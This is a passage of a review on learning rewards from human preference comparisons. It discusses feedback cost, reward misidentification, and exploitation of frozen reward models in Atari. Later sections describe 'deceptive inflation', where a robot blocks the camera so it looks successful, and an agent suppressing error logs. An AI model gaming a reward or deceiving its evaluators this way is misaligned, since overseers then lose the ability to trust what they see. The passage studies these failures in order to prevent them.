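| Ji and Chen, treasure hunt with voting | 50 evaluators | about 60,000 ratings | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Cao and colleagues, window | volunteers | 400 comparisons | 20 to 33 minutes |
| Luu and colleagues, physical arm | one person | 5 or 10 comparisons | under 1 minute |

The smallest figure is also the most misleading, because it leaves out the time someone first spent steering the Sawyer arm through 50 attempts at each task. This almost certainly took far longer than comparing them. Kazantzidis and colleagues also need a person to drive in the simulator, and their simplest version requires answers to up to three questions about each pair.

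People also need time to learn the task and the interface. In Kompatscher and colleagues' study, participants trained for 30 minutes and gave feedback for 42 minutes, in sessions that lasted about two hours in total.

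## What goes wrong when feedback is scarce?

Even if an expert judges every comparison correctly, her answers cover only a small part of what an agent can do. A policy can agree with all of them and still behave badly in situations she never saw.

### Two rewards that fit the same answers

Suppose a robot arm feeds someone with a spoon. In every recorded attempt, the spoon approaches from the front, and the expert prefers attempts that end closer to the mouth. Two reward functions fit her answers. Reward 1 penalises the distance between the spoon and the mouth. Reward 2 penalises how far the spoon is in front of the mouth, so the reward keeps rising after the spoon passes the mouth.

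| Where the spoon ends | Recorded? | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm in front | yes | −30 | −30 |
| 10 cm in front | yes | −10 | −10 |
| 2 cm in front | yes | −2 | −2 |
| At the mouth | no | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind the mouth | no | −20 | 20 |

Both functions give every recorded attempt the same reward, so they predict the expert's answers equally well, and more comparisons between these attempts wouldn't distinguish them. But the best policy under reward 1 stops at the mouth, while the best policy under reward 2 pushes the spoon past the person's head as far as the arm can reach. The two functions could be distinguished by asking the expert to compare a spoon at the mouth with a spoon behind the head.

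Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found this same mistake in a simulated feeding task.

### Endless rallies in Pong

In a 2017 test by Christiano and colleagues, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The cause was similar, as the researchers had collected all the simulated answers, about 5,000 per game, before the agent started learning.

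The clips showed an untrained policy, which presumably missed the ball often and rarely got it past the opponent. The answers would then have contained plenty of information about missing but very little about scoring. A reward model trained on them would give a high reward to an endless rally, because it contains no misses.

In this game, 3,300 answers spread over training were enough for good play, so the timing of the answers mattered more than a few thousand extra. Collecting all the answers at the start also produced poor policies on the simulated robots.

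### Why optimisation finds the errors

Errors in a reward model do little harm while the agent behaves as it did in the clips the expert compared. But training changes the agent's behaviour and favours whatever has a high predicted reward, whether or not the prediction is right.

Suppose Hopper could make 1,000 different movements that the expert has never judged, all of them worth 0. The reward model's errors on them follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the highest of the 1,000 predictions will typically be about 3.2. If a good hop is worth 2 and the model scores it correctly, the agent will choose a worthless movement over hopping. Searching more movements makes this worse, because the highest of a million such predictions would be about 4.9.

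Later queries help because the overrated movement starts to appear in the clips. The expert sees it beside an earlier hop and prefers the hop, so the next fit lowers the movement's score. The agent may then find another overrated movement, so one extra round of queries may not be enough.

Agnihotri and colleagues recently reported this benefit in two benchmark environments. Their method, which adds online comparisons to a stored set, found better policies than DPO and a related method that learned only from stored comparisons.

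### Exploiting a frozen reward model

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) contains the clearest test of continued queries. The agents first imitated human players on nine games, then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons of 1.7-second clips. These clips covered less than 1% of the 50 million training steps. In most runs, a program judged the comparisons.

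The researchers then took the reward model from the most successful run on each game, stopped collecting feedback and trained a new agent on the frozen model. The new agent never did significantly better than the agents that had learned alongside the reward model, although having a fully trained reward from the start should have made learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and its predicted reward rose while its game score collapsed.

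Part of the problem was timing. The reward models generally matched the game score better over 1,000 steps than over 25, and an agent can exploit a reward that arrives slightly too early or too late. For example, if a model rewards the moment just before the agent picks up a key, the agent might repeatedly approach the key and back away.

When queries continued, scores sometimes fell temporarily while the predicted reward rose. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they froze the feedback. This is good evidence that continued queries can correct behaviour the reward model overrates in these games. But the agent has to perform the bad behaviour before anyone can reject it. In the runs with human raters, new answers arrived about every six hours, or every 1.2 million steps, which would be far too slow to stop a physical robot from damaging itself.

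Continuing to query raters also can't correct a reward model when their answers favour the wrong behaviour. In Pong and Breakout, the raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy hit at the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, the rater penalised deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive.

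Another problem was that the program's answers showed which clip was better but not by how much. To learn that one clip is worth far more than another, the model needs comparisons with clips of intermediate value. In Seaquest, where the agent controls a submarine, it never learned to resurface. It scored about 500 points, compared with 12,400 for a similar agent trained on the real score. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this partly to the comparisons, which did not show how much more bringing divers to the surface was worth than shooting enemies. They also attribute it to their penalty for ending a game, which was too small to outweigh the extra shooting time.

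### An accurate reward model with a bad policy

Tien and colleagues showed that a reward model can accurately predict preferences on comparisons it hasn't seen and still produce a useless policy.

The experiments used three simulated tasks: moving an arm's tip to a target, feeding a person, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. To get varied trajectories, the experimenters took a policy that could already do the task and replaced between none and all of its actions with random ones. A program then compared every pair of trajectories. The test comparisons came from 60 separate trajectories. The table gives success rates in per cent for policies trained on the learned rewards, averaged over three runs.

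| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 | 52,326 | True reward | Test accuracy with 52,326 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach target | 4 | 5 | 10 | 83 | 97 |
| Feed person | 6 | 44 | 60 | 99 | 98 |
| Scratch itch | 0 | 0 | 1 | 97 | 93 |

Even 52,326 comparisons weren't enough, so the number of comparisons wasn't the main problem. The learning algorithm wasn't the problem either, because the policies scored highly on the learned rewards. In the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 points on that reward, while the much better policy trained on the true reward scored only 124 on it.

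In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. The true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the force used, but the model also received the joints' speeds. In the recordings, high speed was correlated with slightly higher reward, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. The policy spun the arm much faster than in any recording, so even a small weight produced a large predicted reward. This is *causal confusion*, in which a model relies on a feature that accompanies success without contributing to it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives another example from CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always on the right, so an agent can learn to run right instead of getting the coin.

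Removing the irrelevant features greatly improved the reaching policy, but someone has to know which features are irrelevant. Removing features didn't help with feeding, where the reward model needed the misleading feature, the spoon's position relative to the mouth.

The scratching task was difficult for a different reason. To scratch, the robot must touch the right spot, move far enough from the last point of contact and not press too hard. The model's inputs contained all the information needed to recognise this combination, but the model didn't learn to recognise it. Performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues added a feature that directly recorded whether the robot had scratched.

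This failure doesn't always occur. In Cheetah, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the reward learned from 52,326 comparisons correctly ranked the policy trained on the true reward above the policy trained on the learned reward.

Tien and colleagues also tried collecting new comparisons as the policy trained. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old trajectories, and trained the reward model and policy a little further. The policies remained poor, which seems to conflict with the Atari results. The old comparisons may have outweighed the new ones, or each round of training may have been too short. The researchers call this test preliminary, but it shows that comparing trajectories from the current policy doesn't always repair a reward model that has already learned the wrong features.

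### Penalising uncertain or unfamiliar behaviour

If experts can't compare more trajectories, the agent could avoid behaviour that the reward model can't score reliably. One way is to train several reward models and subtract their disagreement from the predicted reward.

In the spoon example, suppose one model has learned reward 1 and another has learned reward 2. For a spoon 20 cm behind the mouth, they predict −20 and 20, which average 0. Stopping at the mouth also scores 0, so the average alone doesn't favor stopping there. The standard deviation is 20 behind the mouth and 0 at the mouth. Subtracting it from the average lowers the score for the unsafe position to −20, so the agent stops at the mouth.

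Penalising disagreement between the models works only if they disagree. If every recording favours the same misleading feature, all the models may learn it, and the penalty will then be zero where the agent needs it.

Tien and colleagues tested a related penalty that doesn't need disagreement. They trained a separate network to distinguish the recorded states and actions from those of an agent exploiting the learned reward, and used it to penalise behaviour unlike the recordings. None of the four penalty strengths they tried helped. Performance got worse, apparently because the agent could also exploit errors in the second network.

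UBP2's planner also did much worse at opening a drawer when Nabail and colleagues made it avoid uncertain trajectories. Neither of these penalties made the policies safer or more successful, though a better one might.

### Clips that end too soon

A clip of one or two seconds may end before the consequences of an action appear. For example, Hopper might take off well but land on its head after the clip ends. Christiano and colleagues told their raters to judge only what happened in the clip and to ignore how the agent got into its situation.

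Short clips can still work if other clips show the landing. The reward model learns to give low reward for landing on the head, and reinforcement learning then links that low reward to the take-off. This fails if the queries never include landings, or if the harm isn't visible by the time it matters.

Experts may also judge actions by how well they think the agent will act afterwards, as Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. The regret model instead assumes that experts imagine perfect behaviour. The paper's example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it.

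Suppose the short road is worth 10 if the car arrives, the long road is worth 8, and falling off the cliff is worth −100. If the car falls with probability p, the short road is worth 10 − 110p on average, so it is the better choice only if p is below about 1.8%. An expert who imagines a perfect driver will prefer the short road, even if the trained policy will fall off 5% of the time.

Dandekar and colleagues found that changing participants' beliefs about the agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. In separate simulations, assuming a perfect agent often led to worse policies than a more accurate belief did. Telling raters how capable the agent is might therefore help, but the ideal belief depends on how good the policy will be after training, which nobody knows when raters make their comparisons.

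Longer clips are the more obvious remedy. Christiano and colleagues found that each comparison was more useful with longer clips, but they didn't test whether this prevented failures like these. A longer clip also shows only one drive. If the car falls one time in twenty, 95% of complete drives along the cliff will look safe.

### When the expert can't see what matters

Sometimes the evaluator can't see the relevant part of the state. A camera facing a robot hand may not show whether the hand is holding a cup or just blocking the view of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mentions a 2017 case in which people misjudged the movements of a simulated robot hand.

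In this model, the expert forms a belief about what happened from what she can see. She then compares trajectories by the return she expects given that belief, following the Bradley–Terry model. An algorithm that ignores her limited view will train the policy to look good to her. This can go wrong in two ways, depending on whether she is too trusting or too sceptical.

Suppose a successful grip is worth 10. A robot that tries to grip the cup in full view succeeds 70% of the time, so this policy is worth 7 on average. Holding its hand in front of the cup without gripping it is worth 0. But if the expert believes there is an 80% chance that the hidden hand has gripped the cup, blocking the view looks worth 8 to the expert, and the robot learns to do that. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*.

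Now suppose that the robot has learned a reliable grip that is hidden from the camera. The grip is worth 10, but a sceptical expert gives it only a 60% chance of having worked, so it looks worth 6 to her. A slower grip that turns the cup towards the camera is worth 8 and looks worth 8. The robot therefore learns the slower grip, giving up 2 points to reassure her, which is called *overjustification*.

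Lang and colleagues studied the case where any given state always looks the same to the expert. They proved that if a policy looks best to her but isn't, it must show at least one of these faults when compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best to her. The result assumes unlimited answers from the expert, so asking her more questions about the same views won't help.

An algorithm can sometimes correct for the expert's limited view if it knows what she can see and what she believes about the rest. Lang and colleagues tested this on four versions of a toy problem where an agent installs software and a simulated expert sees only a log. The corrected method found the best policy in three versions, and the usual method found it in none. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same in the log whether or not the agent had suppressed error messages, so the algorithm couldn't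 learn from the expert's answers that she disliked the suppression. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck for a similar reason.

With real people, the algorithm would have to estimate these beliefs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) adds that an expert who sees a whole trajectory may still be unable to work out the features that matter to her. Where possible, it is simpler to show her more, for instance with a second camera, than to estimate her beliefs.

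Christiano and colleagues gave raters another simple rule for a pendulum that could swing off the screen. Raters were to prefer a visible pendulum that hadn't fallen to one they couldn't see. This removes the advantage of swinging out of view, but a similar rule could encourage overjustification in other tasks.

### When the reward model can't see it either

The reward model may also lack information that the expert has. Tien and colleagues removed information about the food from the feeding task, but the simulated expert still used it. The arm learned to bring the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, succeeding only 4% of the time. A policy trained on the true reward with the same limited view succeeded 99% of the time, so the failure came from the reward model's lack of information, not the policy's.

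One remedy is to infer the hidden part of the state from what happened earlier. A robot that remembers its last second of movement can distinguish a landing after a flip from a landing after a hop. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse a learner that does this with an imperfect model of the world. They divide the error in the learned reward into three parts:

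- a part that shrinks as the number of comparisons grows
- a part that depends on how accurately the learner infers the hidden state
- a part that comes from a stabilising term in the fitting procedure.

More answers reduce the first part but not the second. Mistakes about the hidden state can also build up over time. Zolnouri and Cayci show that the expected mistake stays below c/(1 − α), where c is the error that the imperfect model adds at each step and α measures how much of the earlier error persists. This bound is 2c when α = 0.5 and 10c when α = 0.9. The guarantee requires α to be below 1, which means that the influence of the past has to fade fairly quickly. The guarantee covers the learned reward, and they leave the policy to later work.

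### Reviewing the finished policy

The failures in Atari and in the feeding task were easy to detect because the researchers had a true reward to compare with. Without a true reward, someone has to watch the finished policy to detect such failures. They should watch new trajectories from that policy, because a reward model can be accurate on old trajectories but inaccurate on new behaviour. Tien and colleagues found that a larger reward network matched the true reward more closely than a smaller one on the recorded trajectories, but less closely on the trajectories the policies produced during training.

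A person would notice a spinning arm at once, even though the reward model was 97% accurate on its test. But these studies didn't measure how many failures a separate group of reviewers would catch, and finding a fault doesn't repair it. Reviewers who watch through the same camera as the original expert may also make the same mistakes. Rare failures are even harder to catch. If a car drives off the cliff once in 50 trips, there is an 82% chance that ten reviewed trips will all look safe.
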